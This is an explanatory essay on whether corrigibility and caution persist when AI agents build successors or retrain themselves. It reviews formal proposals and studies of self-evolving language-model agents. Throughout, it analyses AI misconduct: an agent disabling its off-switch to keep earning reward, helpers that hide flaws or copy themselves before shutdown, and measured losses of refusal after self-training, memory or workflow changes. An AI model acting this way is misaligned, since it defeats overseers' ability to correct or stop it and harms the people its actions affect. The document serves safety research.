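Hudson converts an existing goal into a corrigible version without making the agent worse at its task. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal without giving anything up, and it receives rewards based on that prediction even when it accepts a change. If the prediction is 10, the agent receives 10 for accepting the change and has nothing to gain from resisting.

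By itself, this seems to have the same gap as utility indifference. The robot would rather build a helper that refuses correction if that raises the prediction from 9 to 10. Hudson describes a modification that extends corrigibility recursively to any new agents a corrigible agent creates, so inheritance depends on an added requirement rather than the basic construction. In the discussion under *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, the author argues that the transformed rewards consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour whether or not a model is goal-directed. That is useful for training, but a model that has learned to accept changes to itself may not have learned to require the same of what it builds.

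### Five ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, the author of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single undivided reward cannot produce corrigibility in every situation. His agent has five separate utilities:

| Rank | Utility | Score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works |
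| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities |
| 5 | Task | Anything from −B to B |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α decrease down the table. Nayebi also requires gaps between them, so that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact:

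- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above 0, and at most 1

If B and c are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet these conditions. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and only then pursues the task.

Nayebi's agent is rewarded for waiting, so it waits even if the human is often wrong, whereas the robot in the off-switch game waited only when it expected to learn something from the human's answer. This makes Nayebi's agent corrigible but not necessarily beneficial. In Nayebi's example, the overseer approves everything, and a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm in every round.

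### Inheritance by definition

The multi-round version of the model adds an action called spawn, which starts a new agent from a given program, set of weights or prompt. The state of the world includes a list of all the active subagents. Nayebi calls a policy corrigible if, in every round before shutdown, it meets these conditions:

- If either the human or the agent chooses shutdown, the agent shuts down.
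- The agent does not disable, hide or press the off-switch, and does not increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing.
- Every subagent it spawns meets this condition and the two above in all later rounds.
- Within these limits, the agent pursues its task.

The condition on subagents is recursive, so it also covers subagents of subagents. But it only states what designers want. To satisfy it, Nayebi defines spawn so that every new agent inherits the original agent's five utilities. The agent never chooses between an obedient helper and an unstoppable one, because spawn cannot create an unstoppable one. The proof of the multi-round theorem compares waiting with acting, telling the truth with lying, and low impact with high impact, but it never shows that the agent prefers a corrigible successor.

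Suppose spawn accepted any program. The robot asks its owner to approve either a careful helper, with a task utility of 0.90, or one that ignores the off-switch, with a task utility of 0.99. The robot's own switch works in both cases, so its deference score is the same, and so is its truthfulness score. The impact utility might differ, but only if one of the auxiliary utilities depends on how the helper behaves. The February 2026 workshop version of the paper suggests an auxiliary utility for keeping "the assistant's" values unchanged, meaning the robot's, not the helper's. That version also measures impact against the stepwise inaction baseline, which Armstrong's robots got around by building subagents. If no auxiliary utility distinguishes the two helpers, the robot proposes the one that ignores the off-switch, and the only remaining safeguard is that the owner might refuse.

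Designers could give the agent a reason to pass on its five utilities by adding an auxiliary utility for the share of active subagents that have the same five. This would be easy to define because the model already includes a list of subagents, but it would miss any helper that isn't on the list. Nayebi allows actions such as writing as well as spawning, so an agent could build a helper without using spawn by writing a program into a file that another machine will run.

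Exact copying can also give the owner too many requests to review. If a robot has ten helpers that each have ten helpers, and the robot and every helper wait for a person to approve each action, they generate 111 requests in every round. An owner facing that many requests may start to approve everything, which is when Nayebi's corrigible agent can do harm.

### Checking the multi-round theorem

Nayebi's theorem for several rounds allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. It uses three safety margins, which measure how much better the agent scores in one round by behaving well:

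- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for waiting
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for telling the truth
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅, for avoiding impact

In a game with many rounds, the agent might accept a loss now for a gain later. The theorem therefore assumes that each margin is larger than the most that all later rounds could add or subtract, which is

ε₀ = 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

As before, γ is the discount factor. If the assumption holds, the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact during T rounds is at most

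ε × [1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀)] × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning. With no errors, the chance is 0.

The assumption about the margins is very restrictive. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is always less than α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the sum in ε₀ is more than 4α₄, and ε₀ is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). For Δ₃ to exceed ε₀, 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Requiring all three margins to exceed ε₀ lowers the limit to 1/11. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, the limit is about 0.001.

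The July 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which includes the proofs, gives a looser limit of 1/3 when c is 1. This limit relies on raising α₄ to increase Δ₃ faster than ε₀, but the three weights above α₄ must rise too in order to stay above it, so ε₀ grows at least four times as fast as the calculation allows. For larger values of γ, the paper recommends clipping the rewards (capping their size). If the same cap M applies in every round, no margin can be more than 2M, but later rounds can change the total by 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Such clipping therefore cannot satisfy the assumption when γ is ½ or more.

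An agent with γ below 1/9 hardly plans ahead. A clean kitchen worth 1 now would be worth less than 0.00002 to it five steps later, compared with 0.77 at γ = 0.95, the value used in earlier examples. Even for such an agent, the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. With the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, γ must be below 1/41. At γ = 0.02, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent for just three rounds requires a combined error below about 0.0000003.

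Failing the assumption does not prove that an agent will misbehave, and the first four utilities cover only the current round. But the agent maximises their discounted sum over all rounds, which can give it a reason to break a rule once so that it can keep scoring for following it later. Suppose, with the same weights and γ at 0.95, that the robot expects its owner to switch it off this round, and that it scores nothing for deference after shutdown. If it disables the switch, it loses at most 14 for deference, 5 for switch access and 3 for impact, or 22 in total. It can then score 7 in each later round for asking permission, a discounted total of 7 × 0.95/0.05 = 133. Leaving the task aside, the robot does better by disabling the switch and then asking for permission every round, even though nobody can enforce a refusal.

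The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control by a meter from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For a level of 0.5 and ten rounds, that limit is about 99 per cent. The guarantee that people benefit overall requires the task utility to be at least B in every safe round. B is also the maximum task utility, so the guarantee applies only when every safe round goes as well as possible and the errors are 0.

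None of this affects the single-round result, and longer-sighted agents might still be safe for reasons the theorem does not capture. But neither the theorem nor the definition of spawn shows that such agents would choose corrigible successors. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent would help people make its successors corrigible too. In Nayebi's design, whoever implements spawn is responsible for passing on corrigibility. He also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has altered, will ever break the rules.

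## Whether caution can be checked and corrected across generations

When an agent's design does not guarantee a cautious successor, the agent or the people in charge of it can inspect the successor before switching it on. They can also correct it afterwards, if it lets them. Results in logic limit what an inspection can establish, and researchers disagree about how well later correction would work.

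### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose the kitchen robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a helper that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, T. Building the helper is itself an action, so the robot must first prove that building it is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that a straightforward version of this plan fails. They named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if the helper is an exact copy of the robot:

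1. The robot must prove that everything the helper does will be safe.
2. It cannot go through the helper's actions one by one, because the helper will meet situations the robot has not foreseen.
3. It does know that the helper will act only when T proves the action safe.
4. It therefore needs one more premise, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
5. The robot reasons in T, so T would have to prove this premise about itself.

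Löb's theorem blocks the last step, because it implies that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P. The robot therefore has the premise it needs for actions it has proved safe itself, but not for those it would leave to the helper.

To see why, let P be the false statement "smashing the glasses is safe", and suppose T did prove "if T proves P, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. From these two facts it derives P, and by the premise P is then true. So if T proves L, then P is true, which is what L says. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves L, and therefore P. A proof system that proved its own reliability for every statement would prove every statement, including that smashing the glasses is safe.

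While it is still running, the robot can avoid the obstacle if the helper sends it each proof before acting. The robot can then check the proof and reach the same conclusion itself. This is slow, and it does not help with a successor, which takes over after the robot has stopped running.

### What the responses give up

One response is to give each generation a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that reasons in T₅₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₄₈. The fiftieth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though self-improvement is supposed to make successors more capable.

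Another response, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that when κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the same statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose each robot must prove that its action leads to no harm within κ steps. The successor starts one step later and acts only on a proof of the same kind. The rule lets the first robot conclude that no harm follows within κ − 1 steps of the successor's start. Building the successor takes one harmless step, so the first robot has proved that no harm follows within κ steps, as required. Every later generation can repeat the argument.

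With this method, the robot cannot prove that harm will never happen. A person who trusts the system can substitute any number for κ, but the robot cannot. The method also works better for prohibitions than for tasks. If the successor proves "the kitchen gets cleaned, provided κ is above 0", the robot can conclude only that the kitchen gets cleaned provided κ is above 1, so each handover weakens the guarantee. Some weakening may be desirable, because a robot that trusted its successors completely could leave the cleaning to the next one, which could do the same, and so on forever. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

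Other researchers used probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. According to Demski, Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent still needs some way to hold beliefs about itself. MIRI researchers used reflective oracles for this, but these assume that a computation can have access in advance to the output of any computation, including its own. In his 2024 forum post *seeking collaborators*, Demski objects that this makes trust too easy, since anyone can trust an agent if they can foresee everything it will do.

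Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is more realistic. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It avoids only the inconsistencies that a bookmaker with limited computing power could exploit through bets. A robot that reasons this way could believe that its successor's conclusions are probably right without proving it. But it gives up certainty, and its early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to compute. This is awkward for an agent that makes commitments early and keeps them. In 2024 Demski knew of only a limited result showing that agents based on logical induction would preserve their own way of deciding.

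### Agents that trust their own later choices

In the discussion under his 2024 post, Demski says he has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks it is better to establish safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof for every action. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, defines an earlier agent as trusting a later one if the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one, given the chance.

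Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose the robot will later have to decide what to do about the vase, and asking the owner is worth 6 while acting at once is worth 2. The robot could modify itself now to force one of these responses, which would be worth at most 6. If it knows that its later self will pick the better response, leaving itself alone is also worth 6, so the modification gains nothing. The robot does not need to know which response is better, so the argument could apply to a later self that has thought of things the robot has not.

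The proof rests on strong assumptions, including that the agent's separate choices do not interfere with each other. This excludes situations like Demski's example, in which an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If the agent is 80 per cent sure its other self will choose red, it values red at $4 and green at $2, so it chooses red both times and gets $5. It would have won $10 if it had rewritten itself to always choose green.

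Each self-modification in the main theorem can change only one response and cannot trigger further modifications, so the theorem does not cover an agent that trains a whole successor. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect to be able to relax the restriction on self-modification, but not to remove it, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good when some of its consequences are always still to come.

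The theorem also rules out only a *strict* preference for self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent to some modifications, so the theorem establishes reflective consistency but not reflective stability.

Work on these assumptions continues. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, proposes to replace the assumption about estimating later choices. Under this proposal, an agent that has to reach the best possible result must explore its environment. That would suit a cautious agent poorly, because it avoids trying things to see what happens. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, in order to study when one should trust the other. In a later version, MATS says the research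 would produce advice for AI engineers if it goes well.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post suggested avoiding much of this difficulty by keeping one level of the system fixed, such as the learning algorithm, while everything below it improves. Demski replied that unless someone understands the algorithm in detail, nobody can rule out that it will produce inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees about the whole system would also constrain such agents. The disagreement matters because a fixed outer layer makes the system easier to check only if that layer controls what runs inside it.

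### What no general test can decide

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no tool can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever become incorrigible. His definition of corrigibility covers every subagent the agent ever starts, so such a tool would also have to check all of the agent's descendants.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A helper could behave perfectly while running an unrelated program in the background, then disable its own off-switch if that program ever stops. A tool that could correctly predict whether each helper of this kind will misbehave would also solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. People who watch a helper for long enough will see it misbehave if it ever does,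 but no amount of watching can confirm that it never will.

Nayebi extends the result to scalable oversight, meaning methods in which people use AI systems to help judge other AI systems. He argues that no such method can certify an arbitrary agent as safe for all time, however capable the assisting systems are.

Nayebi then limits the question to whether an agent can break the rules within H steps, rather than whether it ever will. He claims that a checker can answer this in a reasonable time with a randomized test, as long as H grows no faster than polynomially with the length of the agent's description. The developer could also prove the result to an outside auditor with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals whether the agent passed but not its weights or its users' data.

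This claim looks too strong if taken literally. Nayebi counts an agent as safe only if its chance of breaking the rules within H steps is exactly 0. Suppose a helper draws a random number of 100 binary digits and disables its off-switch if the number solves a puzzle hidden in its code. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the helper has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of disabling the switch, and a billion trial runs would almost certainly not reveal the problem. A fast test that was reliable on all such helpers would also solve a large class of puzzles for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. It is safer to take a pass to mean that a violation within H steps is unlikely.

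A helper that waits until step H + 1 also passes. People could repeat the check before each new period, starting from the helper's current state. But a failed check is useful only if they can still stop the helper, so repeated checking depends on the helper accepting shutdown for at least one more period.

### Successors that people can check

Nayebi's impossibility result concerns arbitrary agents, so it does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs. If the helper's program were a table of 200 situations with a response to each, the owner could read it line by line to check it.

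Undecidability is also less of a problem if the checker can return "don't know". Suppose the robot proposes 100 designs for a helper, of which 90 are careful, and the owner builds only those that a checker can prove careful. If the checker succeeds for 40 of them and never wrongly approves a careless one, the owner loses 50 careful designs but builds no careless ones, so the checker's limits reduce usefulness rather than safety. Designers can reduce this loss by having the robot propose only designs that are easy to check or that come with a proof.

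An AI agent is easier to check if its safety-critical part is small. In a robot, for example, a simple circuit could cut power to the motors whenever someone presses a stop button, whatever the planning software outputs. An engineer could verify the circuit without understanding the planner. But the proof would cover only the circuit, and the planner might copy itself to another machine before the power goes off. Proving a broader property, such as "never arranges for harm", would cover this case, but someone would first have to define that property precisely.

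Nayebi lists three options: restricting agents to a checkable class, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on incentives, detection and response. He chooses the last two, arguing that real systems rarely limit what their agents can express. People build agents this way now, but designers could impose such limits if they accepted the loss in performance.

### Why errors might shrink

Checks will miss some faults. In 2017 Paul Christiano argued that people could still correct these later, because a roughly corrigible agent would help them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the central passage. An agent normally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so any distortion in its version of what its overseer wants will persist, or grow if later agents also make copying errors. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's*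 preferences, even while it is partly wrong about what those are, because it knows that the overseer would like the errors fixed.

Suppose the kitchen robot wrongly believes that its owner doesn't mind chipped plates. A robot that valued only its present idea of a good kitchen would build a helper that chips plates too. A corrigible robot would tell the owner what it had assumed, or at least let her inspect and change the helper.

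Christiano compared the set of good-enough agents to a basin, in which anything that starts on the slopes rolls towards the bottom. Suppose each generation adds 1 unit of error, and people then remove four-fifths of the accumulated error with the agent's help. Before each repair, the error is 1 in the first generation, 1.2 in the second and 1.24 in the third, and it never passes 1.25. Without repairs, it would reach 50 by the fiftieth generation. But the basin has an edge, beyond which an agent no longer wants correction. If the edge is at an error of 3, adding 1 unit per generation never takes the agents past it, but a single generation that adds 3 units to the error left over from earlier ones does.

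*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post by Jeremy Gillen, describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design to find problems, work out the causes and design fixes. They need the agent to be corrigible because otherwise it usually has a reason to interfere. On this description, corrigibility removes only the interference, and the engineers still have to find the problems and fix them. The owner can correct the robot's belief about plates only if she finds out about it, and the robot cannot report a mistake that neither of them has noticed.

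### Deference against the grain

Yudkowsky doubts that agents tend towards corrigibility at all. A goal-directed agent normally has a reason to resist correction, so it can accept correction only by making an exception to reasoning that it applies everywhere else. He has compared this to trying to make a system that has learned arithmetic believe that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555, when everything else it knows about addition implies otherwise.

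If he is right, greater capability makes an incomplete repair more dangerous. A slightly flawed robot might accept correction because it sees no way to avoid it. A more intelligent successor with the same flaw could find a way, and could hide the flaw until then. The error would then move the agent out of the basin instead of being corrected.

Christiano's argument concerns a different sort of corrigible agent, one that is act-based. It chooses each action by what its overseer would want it to do now, rather than by how well the action serves a long-term goal of its own, so deference is its ordinary motive. The dispute is therefore partly about what training produces. If training a capable system also gives it long-term goals of its own, the conflict Yudkowsky describes returns, even if its designers meant it to be act-based.

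### Corrigibility as the only goal

MIRI researcher Max Harms largely accepts that corrigibility conflicts with other goals, and proposes removing the other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. In *0. CAST*, his overview of the proposal, Harms argues that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea.

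Suppose a robot values a clean kitchen at 10 and obedience at 8. If its owner tells it to stop halfway through the job, it loses more by obeying than by carrying on. The designers could raise the value of obedience, but a large enough job would outweigh it again. A robot that wants only to keep its owner in control cleans because she asked it to, so it has no competing reason to continue when she tells it to stop.

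This proposal would rely on goal preservation to protect caution. An agent whose whole goal is to keep people in control has a reason to build successors with the same goal, since a successor that escaped control would defeat that goal. It also has a reason to let people change the goal, because the goal includes staying open to change. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, by contrast, protects its goals against changes by people.

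An agent with a slightly wrong idea of control may protect that idea. For example, if it counts its owner as in control whenever she says she is satisfied, it might build successors that are very good at satisfying her. Whether it would welcome a correction depends on whether its mistaken idea of control still allows one.

Harms has since written that parts of his proposal need a serious update. He still favours corrigibility as a target, but he found that his draft formula could reward an agent for ruining the universe. He also came to doubt the basin metaphor, because a small change to a mind does not necessarily cause a small change in its corrigibility. For example, one kind of neural network might come close to perfect corrigibility but be unable to reach it. Engineers would see each version behave a little better than the last and conclude that more small changes would make it perfectly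 corrigible, when the remaining improvement required a different architecture.

Experiments could help settle some of this, but few people have tried them. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal: no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested it.

### Fifty generations

The chance that caution lasts across generations can depend heavily on whether people can restore it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new generation has a 2 per cent chance of losing its caution, independently of the others, and that nobody can restore it. The chance that caution survives 50 generations is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If people repair four in five losses before the next generation begins, the chance of a lasting loss falls to 0.4 per cent per generation, and the chance that caution survives 50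 generations rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82 per cent.

| What happens to a 2 per cent loss per generation | Chance that caution survives 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Nobody repairs it | 36% |
| People repair four in five losses | 82% |
| The share repaired falls steadily from four in five to none | 55% |
| A check stops nine in ten careless successors, with no later repair | 90% |
| The same check, and people repair four in five of the losses it misses | 98% |

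Christiano rejects the first row's assumption that a loss is permanent. He expects most faults to leave an agent that still wants its overseers to find and fix them. Yudkowsky would dispute the constant repair rate in the second row, because he expects repairs to become harder as agents become more capable. That is closer to the third row, or worse if later generations also lose their caution more often. Harms hopes to lower the 2 per cent figure by giving the agent no other goal that it would give up its caution to pursue. He later came to doubt this could be judged from behaviour, since steady improvement may not show how near a design is to being safe. The same doubt applies to any estimate of these rates from early generations.

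The last row also assumes that people can repair the faults that escape the check as easily as any others, which may well be false. A successor that passes inspection because its fault appears only in rare situations will also seem well behaved to its overseers. If they miss exactly the faults that the check missed, their repairs leave the chance of survival at 90 per cent.

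## What happens when language models retrain themselves or train successors

The loss rates in the examples above were invented, but researchers have begun to measure real losses in agents built on language models, mostly over short runs of updates in which an agent learns from its own work. There is less evidence about models that train other models, and much of it concerns what they can do when people ask them to make another model safer.

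### Caution as a learned tendency

Most of the agents in earlier sections had a utility function that designers could try to build caution into, but a language model has no explicit utility function. Developers instead adjust its weights with examples and rewards until it tends to decline harmful requests, and later training for some other purpose changes the same weights. An agent's stored instructions and memories also affect how cautious it is, because the model reads them before it acts.

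*SafeEvo* (2026) reports an attempt to find this tendency inside Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers isolated "refusal circuits", sets of internal components that can produce a refusal, and followed them through the first few stages of safety training. They compared each stage with the next by Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The circuits changed gradually, and the model had several working circuits that shared only some components. Freezing one set of components might therefore fail to preserve the model's refusals.

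This kind of caution is like the habit described earlier that is not part of the agent's utility function, except that a language model can lose it without anyone, including the model, deciding to remove it.

### An update rule with no term for caution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues describe an agent by four components that can change: its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers). Let θᵢ stand for all four components before task i. The task leaves a record of what the agent did, τᵢ, and some feedback, rᵢ. An update rule f then produces the next version of the agent:

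θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Designers choose the rule f to maximise the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where u usually measures performance. Suppose one rule raises an agent's success rate from 70 to 75 per cent without changing how often it refuses harmful requests, while another raises it to 76 per cent but halves the refusal rate. If none of the tasks includes a harmful request, the second rule scores higher, and the designers would learn about the drop in refusals only from a separate safety test.

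Shao and colleagues ran such tests for each of the four components and called the harmful changes they found misevolution.

### Training on self-generated tasks

Shao and colleagues' main test of self-training used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. They compared four Qwen2.5 models with the versions this training produced.

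| Model | HarmBench: safe replies | SALAD-Bench: safe replies | RedCode-Gen: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not reported |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not reported |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and each comes with a trained classifier that judges the replies. RedCode-Gen contains requests for malicious software, and GPT-4o judged the replies. On a fourth test, HEx-PHI, all four models also became less safe.

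Some of these falls are small. The first model gave safe replies to 256 of the 400 HarmBench requests before training and 238 afterwards, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the falls on SALAD-Bench, which has over 21,000 requests, or in the smaller coding model, which refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious software before training and only one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety fell gradually, so no single update was responsible.

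None of the models was very cautious initially, because developers normally teach a model to refuse after they have made the base version. These tests therefore show the loss of a weak tendency. *SafeEvo* found working refusal circuits in base models too, which is some evidence that this tendency exists. A model with ordinary safety training, Llama3.1-70B-Instruct, also became less safe on a test of agents after training on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated.

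Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage to the first model with a short round of safety training. The model then gave safe replies to 251 of the 400 HarmBench requests, recovering 13 of the 18 safe replies it had lost. That is a fairly good result for so little training, but they tried it on a model whose loss was small.

### The computer-use agent

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It learns from exercises set by another model, which get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it before and after this training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks.

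After the training, the agent completed an unsafe action in 55.3 per cent of all cases, up from 39.5 per cent before. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. In some cases, the agent had refused a harmful instruction outright or avoided a phishing website before the training, but afterwards carried out the instruction or clicked on the website. For example, when a user asked for a horrific picture and a threatening caption in an ordinary video, to frighten people on social media, the trained agent opened an image editor and typed the caption.

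Training made the agent better at using a computer, so it may have finished unsafe tasks it would previously have attempted and failed, without becoming less cautious. Shao and colleagues partly address this by having GPT-4o judge whether the agent *intended* an unsafe action, and this measure also got worse in most categories. Each category had only about 14 cases, too few to say much about any one of them. In the category about the tests websites use to keep out bots, unsafe completions fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent.

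### Memory that weakens refusal

An agent can also become less cautious while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues ran the coding agent SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through 50 real software problems in three rounds. After each round, the agent condensed its attempts into strategies for later use. The researchers then added these strategies to its prompt and gave it the 160 RedCode-Gen requests.

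| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before it had any memories | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memories | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memories and a warning to treat them as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent had refused 159 of the requests. With its memories, it refused 87 and fully complied with 33, and the other 40 replies apparently fell in between. None of its memories were about malicious software.

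The comparison also changed the prompt, not just the memory. Before, the prompt only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, a longer prompt also included an instruction to learn from its successes and use its strategies to complete the current task. That instruction could weaken refusals even if the memories were blank. The warning in the last row supports this suspicion, because a change of wording alone restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals. A fairer test would use the longer prompt in both cases and vary only the contents of the memories.

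The owner of this agent could restore its original behaviour by deleting the strategies, because the weights had not changed. A model that has trained itself is harder to restore unless its developer has kept the old weights. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification and keeping earlier versions that are known to be safe.

They also studied memories that recorded which actions had earned good feedback. In 40 hand-written cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they gave seven models records of three past successes and three past failures. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had worked before but harmed the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. They never did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The result shows how models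 respond to a misleading record, but because the researchers chose the memories themselves, it doesn't show how often an agent would build such a record.

In a longer simulation, the record built up from conversations. A customer-service agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then issued an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to offer refunds inappropriately. The change was sudden, unlike the slow decline in self-training. But some of the simulated customers' feedback directly rewarded bad behaviour. One simulated customer had instructions to give a high score only if the sales representative lied about a drone.

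### Losing caution by picking the best answer

In the workflow experiment, Shao and colleagues left the weights and memory unchanged and used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a language model. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds it settled on a harmless-looking arrangement in which the model answers three times and a further step chooses among the answers. The refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

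The choosing step tended to pick the more detailed answer, and refusals contain little detail. If each of the three answers independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the choosing step picked a refusal only when all three were refusals, the final rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. Answers from the same model are not independent, but the calculation shows how selection alone could produce a fall of this size. This is a small-scale example of a problem with quantilizers, which choose from the top of a trusted distribution and so make its rare bad acts more likely. Instructing the model to consider safety in the choosing step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 per cent.

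Two other tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* show that agents were careless about tools, but not that they had ever been more careful. In one, eight models made tools for a harmless task and later reused them in a riskier one, where they behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In the other, six models had to package software that contained hidden malicious code, and the most careful refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. A prompt that asked for a safety assessment raised that model's refusal rate to 69 per cent.

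### Tests with better controls

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models. They let agents store experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. As a control, they replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

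| Model | Without experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer prompt made little difference, so the content of the experience seems to have caused the drop in safety. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe, although every memory was harmless. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

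Zhao and colleagues then read through the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memories described how to do a task, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and the agent followed the procedure in a setting where it should have stopped. In others, the agent had only learned from its memories to format its output correctly. It had already lacked caution, but had seemed safe because its commands did not work. These formatting cases made up between 18 and 39 per cent of the failures in the household test, depending on the model, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at the top of the range.

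Das, Viswanathan and colleagues built *SEABench* to trace failures to particular updates. An agent acts as a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, health records and finances. It works through ordinary tasks, receives feedback, and may revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off updates and give it new tasks it could complete safely. A paired agent that never updates itself does the same tasks. In one example, feedback led an agent to write itself an instruction that was useful at the time but later caused it to disclose access information to someone who did not need it. The paired agent withheld the information.

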